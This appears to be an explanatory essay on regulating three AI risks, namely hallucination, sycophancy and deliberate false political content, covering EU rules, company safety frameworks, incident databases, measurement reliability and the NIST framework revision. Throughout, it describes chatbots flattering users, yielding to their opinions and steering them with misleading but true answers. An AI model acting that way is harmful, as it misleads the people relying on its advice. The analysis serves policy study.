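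Free speech protections are a serious obstacle to regulating false political content. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-generated election material because it violated the First Amendment. A state may find it easier to require suicide-prevention procedures than to decide which political videos are deceptive.

### Company thresholds and published results

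Some developers have their own safety frameworks, which set capability levels at which they will take extra precautions. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if it could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. The threshold depends on what a model can do, and a sycophantic model that leads thousands of users into small mistakes might never reach it.

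OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion from the categories tracked in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It said it would deal with the risk through rules for its models, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. These measures can work well against a known campaign on OpenAI's own service, but they don't specify in advance how persuasive a model must be before the company holds it back.

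The EU code narrows this difference. As a signatory, OpenAI must include a tier for harmful manipulation in the framework it submits to the AI Office, regardless of which risks it tracks elsewhere. The public may not see the details, because signatories only have to publish summaries, and only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

Most of what outsiders learn comes from system cards, the uneven documents that developers publish about a model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, from August 2025, reported that in early measurements sycophancy had fallen by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users, compared with the latest GPT-4o. It also reported a 26% lower hallucination rate for the main GPT-5 model than for GPT-4o. OpenAI has since replaced both models, but the way it presented the results still matters, because a 69% fall could mean from 10% of answers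 to 3.1%, or from 1% to 0.3%, and the number of people affected would be very different.

The company also chose the tests, the scoring method and the comparison model, so readers can't safely compare such figures with those from another developer's card. For influence operations, the nearest equivalent is usually a threat report about accounts the company has banned, and readers can learn little from it about the next model.

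The confidential report that the EU code requires is more useful here because it must include the results of all relevant tests, how the company scored them, and at least five randomly chosen examples from each test. A regulator can use the examples to check whether the grader marked correct answers as hallucinations. Five examples are far too few to check an error rate, but the AI Office can ask for more.

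### What incident databases miss

Incident databases, of which the AI Incident Database is the best known, collect harms that have already happened, mostly from news reports. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), Megan Li and colleagues analysed 499 publicly reported incidents and found that most arose from how people used a system but harmed people other than the user. One would expect this pattern from deepfakes and fraud, but it is less typical of sycophancy, which normally harms the user first.

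The finding describes reported incidents, and journalists don't report harms at random. A fake video of a candidate is likely to be reported because it is public, easy to explain and embarrassing to someone important. A man who loses his savings after a chatbot praises his business plan may not realize that this counts as an incident, so his case is less likely to be reported.

This can badly distort a comparison, as an example with invented figures shows. If there are 100 harmful political fakes in a year and journalists report half of them, the database gains 50 entries. If sycophantic advice seriously harms 10,000 people in the same year and one case in 1,000 becomes public, the database gains ten. It would then contain five times as many political fakes as sycophancy cases, although sycophancy caused harm 100 times as often.

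Trends have the same problem, because the number of entries can rise when AI does more harm, when more people use it, or when editors become interested in the subject. A database is still good evidence that a kind of harm can happen, and a detailed entry may show which safeguard failed.

The bias matters for regulation because companies following the EU code look for serious incidents in media reports, social media and incident databases. A harm that nobody publicises may therefore be missing from official reports as well. Companies could partly correct for this by checking a random sample of conversations, with proper privacy protection. If 12 of 10,000 sampled conversations contained a dangerous false answer about medicine, the company could estimate the rate at 0.12%, which it could not do from news stories.

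The table compares the duties for each risk.

| Risk | Test before release | Monitoring after release | Binding duty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Factual and document-based tests, voluntary unless an EU provider needs them to assess a systemic risk | User feedback, samples of real answers, court and incident records | EU: report deaths and serious harm, and assess election risks on very large services. US: general consumer-protection law | Many small errors trigger no report, and no law sets a maximum rate |
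| Sycophancy | Flip tests and advice tests, voluntary in most cases | Samples of long conversations; approval ratings can mislead | EU: report serious harm to mental health. California and New York: suicide procedures for companion chatbots | Bad advice short of a crisis goes unreported, and companies choose their own limits |
| Deliberate false political content | Manipulation tests, which the EU code requires for the most advanced models | Investigations of misuse by AI companies, risk assessments by large platforms | EU: assess and reduce systemic risks under the AI Act and election risks under the Digital Services Act | Widespread false belief is no trigger for an incident report, and small campaigns can fall below the threshold |

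## Are these risks objective?

Suppose a safety authority wants to track hallucination, sycophancy and deliberate false political content in every country with one set of tests. It would be relying on an argument with four premises:

1. There is a fact about whether a given output is an instance of the risk.
2. Assessors who follow the same procedure reach the same result, apart from chance.
3. The rate they measure rises and falls with harm outside the test.
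4. Somebody can set the acceptable level without taking sides on contested values.

If all four premises are true, the same tools can monitor each risk everywhere. No major framework sets out this argument, and NIST in effect rejects the last premise by letting each organisation choose its own risk tolerance. But anyone who wants one limit for a whole market depends on all four premises. The premise about harm is easy to overlook, because two laboratories can agree exactly on a measurement that doesn't predict harm.

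### Facts and agreement

An assessor usually needs more than the output to apply any of the three labels.

| Risk | What makes an output an instance | What the assessor needs besides the output |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | It is false or unsupported, and the model presents it as fact | A reference answer or the source document |
| Sycophancy | It agrees, praises or yields more than the facts or good judgement warrant | The answer the model would have given without the user's cue, and a standard for proper agreement |
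| Deliberate false political content | Somebody made or spread it to deceive an audience about politics | Evidence of purpose and distribution, and somebody to rule on what is false or misleading |

Of the three risks, hallucination has the firmest ground truth. For example, anyone with access to a court's records can check whether a judgment exists. Answers to open questions are harder to check. Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, point out that accuracy usually means agreement with a reference set that somebody chose in advance, and that people dispute what is true in politics, history and ethics. This limits the first premise but does not refute it, because most questions about drug doses have a reference answer, even though many of a history teacher's questions do not.

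Matching rates can also hide disagreement. Suppose two assessors mark the same 1,000 answers and each flags 20 as hallucinations. Both report a rate of 2%, and they give the same mark to 980 answers. But if only ten answers are on both lists, they disagree about 20 of the 30 that either of them flagged. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for the matches that chance would produce:

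kappa = (0.98 − 0.9608) ÷ (1 − 0.9608) ≈ 0.49

Here 0.98 is the observed agreement, and 0.9608 is the agreement expected if two people each flagged 2% of answers at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A regulator should therefore ask for the marks on individual answers as well as the two rates.

It is a factual question whether a user's opinion changed a sycophantic model's answer, but judging whether the answer changed too much requires a baseline. The evidence provides one for a claim about a drug. Researchers have used strangers' answers to assess advice about a marriage, but those answers only offer a comparison and don't show which advice is correct.

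Experts don't supply a ready-made baseline either. In the survey by Ye and colleagues, the reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.18. Averaging several experts helps, and the standard Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of an average of *k* of them:

reliability = 0.18*k* ÷ (1 + 0.18(*k* − 1))

For 20 experts this gives 0.81, so a testing body could get fairly stable labels by paying 20 experts to judge each kind of behaviour. But "stable" only means that another 20 experts from the same pool would give similar averages. A panel from a country where people expect more deference might give different ones.

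Deliberate false content is different because it depends on intent. Whether somebody meant to deceive is a fact about that person, so the first premise can be true even when no outsider can establish that fact. But investigators may find it difficult to agree, because one who has an AI company's logs may reasonably reach a different conclusion from one who has only the finished post.

Somebody also has to decide what is false. Professional fact-checkers agree more than their critics might expect. Sian Lee and colleagues reported in 2023 that Snopes and PolitiFact, two American fact-checking organisations, reached truly conflicting verdicts on only one of the 749 claims that both had checked. Chloe Lim had earlier compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post* and found less agreement on partly true statements. She also found that the two seldom checked the same statements. Political judgement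 can therefore influence which statements are checked, even if the verdicts match.

### Does the measured rate follow the harm?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl developed the idea in 1955 for qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety. An anxiety questionnaire might produce perfectly repeatable scores but measure how willing people are to admit to anxiety instead of how anxious they are.

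AI benchmarks have the same problem. In 2025 Andrew Bean and colleagues published a review, carried out with 29 experts, of 445 language model benchmarks. Only 16% used statistical tests to compare models, and many were presented as measures of qualities with vague or disputed definitions, such as reasoning or harmlessness.

One way to check construct validity is to see whether two tests of the same quality rank models in a similar order. Sycophancy tests fail this check. Huang and Zhang compared two kinds of pressure, and the resulting rankings were practically unrelated. Either "sycophancy" is one name for several separate tendencies, or at least one of the tests measures something else. In either case, a single sycophancy score has no clear meaning, though a score for one named behaviour can have one.

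Hallucination tests are more useful if their names specify whether they measure recall of facts or faithfulness to a document. A common test for false political content is whether a model will write a fake statement by a candidate. A person can write such a statement themselves in a minute, so a model's refusal rate could rise a lot without reducing the number of fakes voters see.

A test with an accurate name must still predict how a model performs in real use. Li and colleagues cite research in which models gave worse answers to people who wrote informally or made grammatical mistakes. The research is from 2022 and 2023, so somebody should repeat it on current models, but it shows how a test made only of well-written questions could mislead. Suppose a chatbot is wrong 2% of the time for most customers and 6% of the time for the 20% who write poor English. Its overall error rate is 2.8%,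 and 43% of its errors go to customers who write poor English. A tester who used only well-written questions would report 2% and miss the higher risk to those customers.

There is very little evidence on the link between a model's score and the harm it does. Researchers could test this link by comparing pharmacies that use models with different error rates and counting the dosing mistakes that reach patients. If pharmacies with more accurate models had just as many of these mistakes, the score would be a poor guide to safety, even if laboratories had measured it carefully.

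### Which mistake is worse?

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid value judgements when they accept or reject a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists have to decide how much evidence is enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. The claim that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient needs more evidence than the claim that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

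The same reasoning applies to an election office that must decide whether to remove a suspicious video. Let *p* be the probability that the video is fake. Removing it does less expected harm than leaving it up when

*p* > harm of removing a genuine video ÷ (harm of removing a genuine video + harm of leaving up a fake)

An official who thinks leaving up a fake is four times as bad as removing a genuine video should remove a video if the probability that it is fake is above 20%. If she thinks removing a genuine video is four times as bad as leaving up a fake, she should remove it only if that probability is above 80%. Two officials could therefore agree that a video has a 50% chance of being fake and still make opposite decisions, without either misreading the evidence.

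The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do. This is good advice for a testing laboratory, which can publish a model's error rate without declaring the model safe. But Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted that the evidence supports it.

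The philosopher Heather Douglas showed in 2000 that such judgements can also affect the data. Her main example was research on whether dioxins cause cancer in rats. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers on three occasions and counted different numbers of tumours. A pathologist who is anxious not to miss a cancer is more likely to see one on a borderline slide than a pathologist who is worried about needless regulation. Someone marking a chatbot's answers has to make the same kind of judgement about a claim that is almost right. A rule for doubtful cases makes the markers consistent, but whoever writes the rule still has to choose which kind of error to favour.

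Setting a limit involves different values for each of the three risks. A stricter limit on hallucination means more "I don't know" answers. A stricter limit on sycophancy may make a model ignore valid corrections, and a stricter limit on political content may remove honest speech. People disagree much more about the harm of removing honest speech than about the harm of leaving a question unanswered, so they will find it hardest to agree on a common limit for political content.

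### Objective and perceived risk

An older debate is about whether experts measure the real risk while the public only perceives it. In 1987 the psychologist Paul Slovic reported how different groups ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters put nuclear power first, and experts put it 20th. The experts' judgements followed the estimated number of deaths per year. The public also considered factors such as whether a hazard was unfamiliar, involuntary or potentially catastrophic. Slovic concluded that the dangers are real but that there is no such thing as "objective risk", because measuring risk requires choosing what to count.

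Kristin Shrader-Frechette, a philosopher of science, argued in 1991 that a risk assessment can be objective if it survives criticism, including from the people exposed to the risk. She disagreed with those who reduced risk either to experts' numbers or to social attitudes. Sven Ove Hansson, also a philosopher, takes a similar middle position, arguing that a statement about risk contains both facts and values and that it is a mistake to ignore either.

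Hansson's position fits the AI risks best. Suppose sycophantic advice and political fakes each cause losses of £1 million a year. Somebody who counts only money will rank them equally. Many people would consider the fakes worse because somebody inflicted them on voters deliberately, whereas chatbot users at least chose to ask for advice. These people aren't mistaken about the facts. But if they believed that fakes had decided the last election, they would be making a factual claim that nobody has shown to be true. A regulator should take into account their view that deliberate harm is worse, but correct their belief about the election.

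### The comparison with medicine and engineering

Other fields also set limits by judgement, but the quantities they measure, such as blood pressure and weight, are not matters of opinion. American guidelines diagnose high blood pressure from 130/80, while European ones use 140/90 for readings taken in a clinic. A patient at 135/85 therefore has high blood pressure under the American guidelines but not the European ones, although doctors following either would get the same reading. Engineers similarly design a bridge to carry more than the heaviest expected load, and how much more depends partly on how much safety people want to pay for.

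This is a good reply to anyone who thinks measuring AI risks is pointless because values play a role. Even without the fourth premise, if the other premises hold, countries can use a shared test to measure a rate and each choose its own limit. The fourth premise is necessary only for a common limit.

Doctors trust blood pressure readings because decades of evidence link them to what happens to patients. A 2002 analysis of 61 studies covering a million adults found that, between the ages of 40 and 69, each additional 20 points of systolic pressure (the higher number) was associated with more than double the rate of death from stroke. No hallucination or sycophancy score has comparable evidence linking it to harm. This missing evidence is therefore a bigger weakness in the argument than the role of values.

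The comparison also helps show which tools can work everywhere. A check for invented citations can be nearly the same in every country. A test of drug advice can use one method but needs local answer keys, because countries approve different medicines and doses. A sycophancy tester can compare answers with and without the user's opinion anywhere, but would need local judges to say how much softening of criticism is normal. For false political content, investigators can use the same tools to examine a recording in any country, but they have to establish its purpose case by case.

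In its recent work on testing, NIST also favours adapting tests to each organisation. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft, open for comment until October 2026, that gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own evaluations instead of relying on uniform tests. The results are more relevant to each organisation but harder to compare. A sensible compromise would be for every organisation to use a small common test and a larger one designed for its own users.

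### True statements that mislead

Even a perfect measure of factual error would miss some of the harm that concerns Li and colleagues. They describe an "accuracy paradox", in which efforts to make models more accurate can hide other harms or make them worse. For example, greater accuracy can lead to over-trust, because people check less when a system is usually right. Li and colleagues also discuss three kinds of output that an accuracy rule would miss.

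The first is the misleading truth, where a chatbot can influence someone without saying anything false, by choosing which facts to mention, in what order and in what tone. Li and colleagues call such answers "not inaccurate". They mention a user who reported that ChatGPT had recommended a nutrition programme, with a working link, during a conversation about sushi. An OpenAI engineer attributed this kind of case to hallucination and denied that the company was running adverts. But if a company did insert adverts this way, the product, price and link could all be correct, so a fact-checker would find no errors.

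Flattery is hard to assess objectively because a model can praise a business plan without making any checkable claim. Accuracy tests that use one question at a time also don't measure how a model may adapt to a user over a long conversation.

The last is a narrowing of views. If a chatbot always gives the mainstream answer, users may think everyone agrees, and people with other views may stop expressing them. Li and colleagues cite a comparison of 21 models from seven providers that found measurable political leanings, and an experiment with 293 writers in which stories written with AI help were more similar to one another. They worry that accuracy rules would encourage developers to make chatbots give the safest conventional answer, even where people reasonably disagree.

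Li and colleagues find that EU law mostly fails to cover these harms. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires personal data to be accurate and lets people have errors corrected. This works for a wrong address in a customer file, but a model may produce a false claim about somebody in one conversation and not in the next, so there may be no single record to correct. The Digital Services Act requires online services to report how accurate their automated content moderation is, which doesn't help when a system works accurately and still steers its users. In another version of the paper, which compares the EU with the United States, they describe American law as more flexible but lacking coherent safeguards.

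They read the AI Act's ban on manipulation slightly too narrowly. They say it covers only intentional manipulation, but it also mentions techniques that have the effect of distorting behaviour, whatever the objective. They are right that the ban requires significant harm.

The paradox is the weakest part of the paper. Li and colleagues don't show that making a model more accurate has increased harm overall, and they accept that accuracy is worth pursuing. The experiment with writers shows that AI can make stories more alike, but not that accuracy rules would have this effect. They also stretch the word "hallucination" to include flattery, oversimplification and poorer answers to badly written prompts. These are real problems, but putting them under one name would weaken the category assessors can most easily agree on.

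*Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* describes similar faults, including small mistruths, oversimplified answers and a bias towards common beliefs. It attributes them to developers' design choices, because developers balance truthfulness against other qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness. On this view, a company makes a value judgement about truth before anyone sets a limit on errors.

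### What democracy needs from the truth

How serious these harms are depends partly on what one thinks democracy is for. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *LLMs, Truth, and Democracy*, identifies five dangers. People may believe false statements, deliberate or not. They may become unable to tell true from false. They may hear only their own group's version of events, or stop caring about truth. Models trained on old text, and increasingly on one another's output, may keep repeating claims that are no longer true.

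How much any of this matters depends on the theory of democracy. On a minimal theory, which Coeckelbergh associates with the economist Joseph Schumpeter, citizens only have to choose between competing leaders. On deliberative theories they also have to reason together about the common good, which requires some shared facts and a willingness to change their minds. Widespread fakes might change no votes but convince half the population that no recording can be trusted. The damage would be severe on a deliberative theory but limited on the minimal one, since people would still vote and the winner would still take office. Two assessors who hold different theories could therefore agree on every measurement and still rate the severity very differently.

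Coeckelbergh prefers the more demanding theories and recommends regulation, independent journalism and better political education. His paper is a philosophical overview of why these dangers would matter, not how common they are. The evidence so far is mixed. In experiments, a fake video of Barack Obama left more people uncertain than deceived, which supports the worry about confusion. The worry about closed groups looks weaker for chatbots, because in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who leaned in opposite directions moved closer together after talking to an ordinary chatbot. Web search makes models less likely to keep repeating old facts, but it can't supply the feelings and experiences that citizens have never written down, which Coeckelbergh thinks democracies also need.

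### The case for a narrow target

The best argument for sticking to factual accuracy is that a regulator can enforce it. A company facing a large fine needs to know in advance what it must do. An inspector can check a clear rule against inventing court judgments, but a rule against narrowing the range of public opinion is unclear, and an official would have to decide which opinions deserve more room.

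A vague duty of balance could lead AI companies to have their models decline political questions. American broadcasters faced a similar duty from 1949, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) began requiring them to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. The FCC abandoned this "fairness doctrine" in 1987, having concluded that stations were avoiding controversial subjects to prevent complaints. Li and colleagues accept that heavy state involvement could look like censorship, but add that without regulation private companies control the infrastructure of public debate.

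Besides counting false statements or policing opinion, testers could measure whether a text misleads its readers. In American advertising law, the Federal Trade Commission considers the overall impression an advert makes on consumers, so an advert can be deceptive even if every sentence in it is true. Companies and regulators can use consumer surveys as evidence of that impression. Similarly, a tester could have 200 people read a chatbot's summary of a drug leaflet and then ask them whether the drug is safe in pregnancy. If 60 of them wrongly say yes, the summary is misleading, whether or not it contains a false sentence. This would be a narrow and repeatable test for one of the harms that accuracy scores miss.

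An inspector could run similar tests for flattery, by asking the same question as two users with opposite views, and for some narrowing of opinion, by checking whether an answer mentions a disagreement among recognised experts. These tests would not capture everything that worries Li and colleagues. A slow convergence of opinion across a whole society would probably remain a subject for research, because an inspector could hardly attribute it to one company's model.

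### The order to revise NIST's framework

In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan ordered references to misinformation removed from NIST's framework, which tested how far a risk framework can stay out of politics. According to IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, the plan also said that AI companies doing business with the government must offer systems that reflect "truth rather than social engineering agendas", so its supporters were appealing to objectivity too.

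The main argument for the deletion is that a government agency shouldn't encourage companies to suppress claims that officials consider false. Officials and companies can be wrong or too confident. In February 2021 Facebook began removing posts that said Covid-19 was man-made, and in May it stopped because the question was still under investigation. Although NIST's framework is voluntary, companies may follow it to please the government or to protect themselves in court. Supporters can also argue that "misinformation" is too broad for a technical standard, since it covers everything from a wrong polling date to an unpopular opinion about a vaccine.

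Critics can reply that deleting the word only removes a heading that companies and their assessors could share, and doesn't stop anybody from being deceived. They can also object that a government which decides what counts as a "social engineering agenda" is itself ruling on truth. If one administration can delete a risk for political reasons, the next can add one, so companies have less reason to treat the framework as technical advice.

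The plan left NIST with some work on political content. According to slides by NIST (2026) for an advisory committee in March, the agency's other tasks included evaluating Chinese models for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship. Testing for a foreign state's censorship differs in principle from discouraging what Americans may say. But the method of measurement is much the same, because in both cases somebody has to list claims and decide which answers match them.

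The slides also mention turning a NIST programme for evaluating deepfake detection into a formal guideline. This work could survive a change of government more easily, because judging whether a recording is synthetic is much less political than judging whether its message is misleading. NIST could also replace "misinformation" with narrower terms, such as false statements about when, where and how to vote. Election offices publish the correct answers, so assessors of any party could grade a chatbot's answers the same way. This narrower term would not cover invented witnesses or a misleading video of a candidate.

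The order concerns the 2023 framework and does not name the separate profile for generative AI, which lists information integrity as a risk, although NIST might change both. A deletion would most affect the risks on which there is already the least agreement. Even a complete deletion would have little effect on tests for invented drug doses or court cases, because companies can record these as confabulation.

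More than 16 months after the order, NIST does not appear to have published a new version of its framework. It describes the revision as "in progress" in a notice above the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). NIST can change its vocabulary quickly when it has to, as it did with "super intelligence", but rewriting the framework may take longer because NIST produced the original through workshops and two public drafts, and may want to consult again. It has continued to build on the existing version, and in April 2026 it released a concept note for another profile, on AI in critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.
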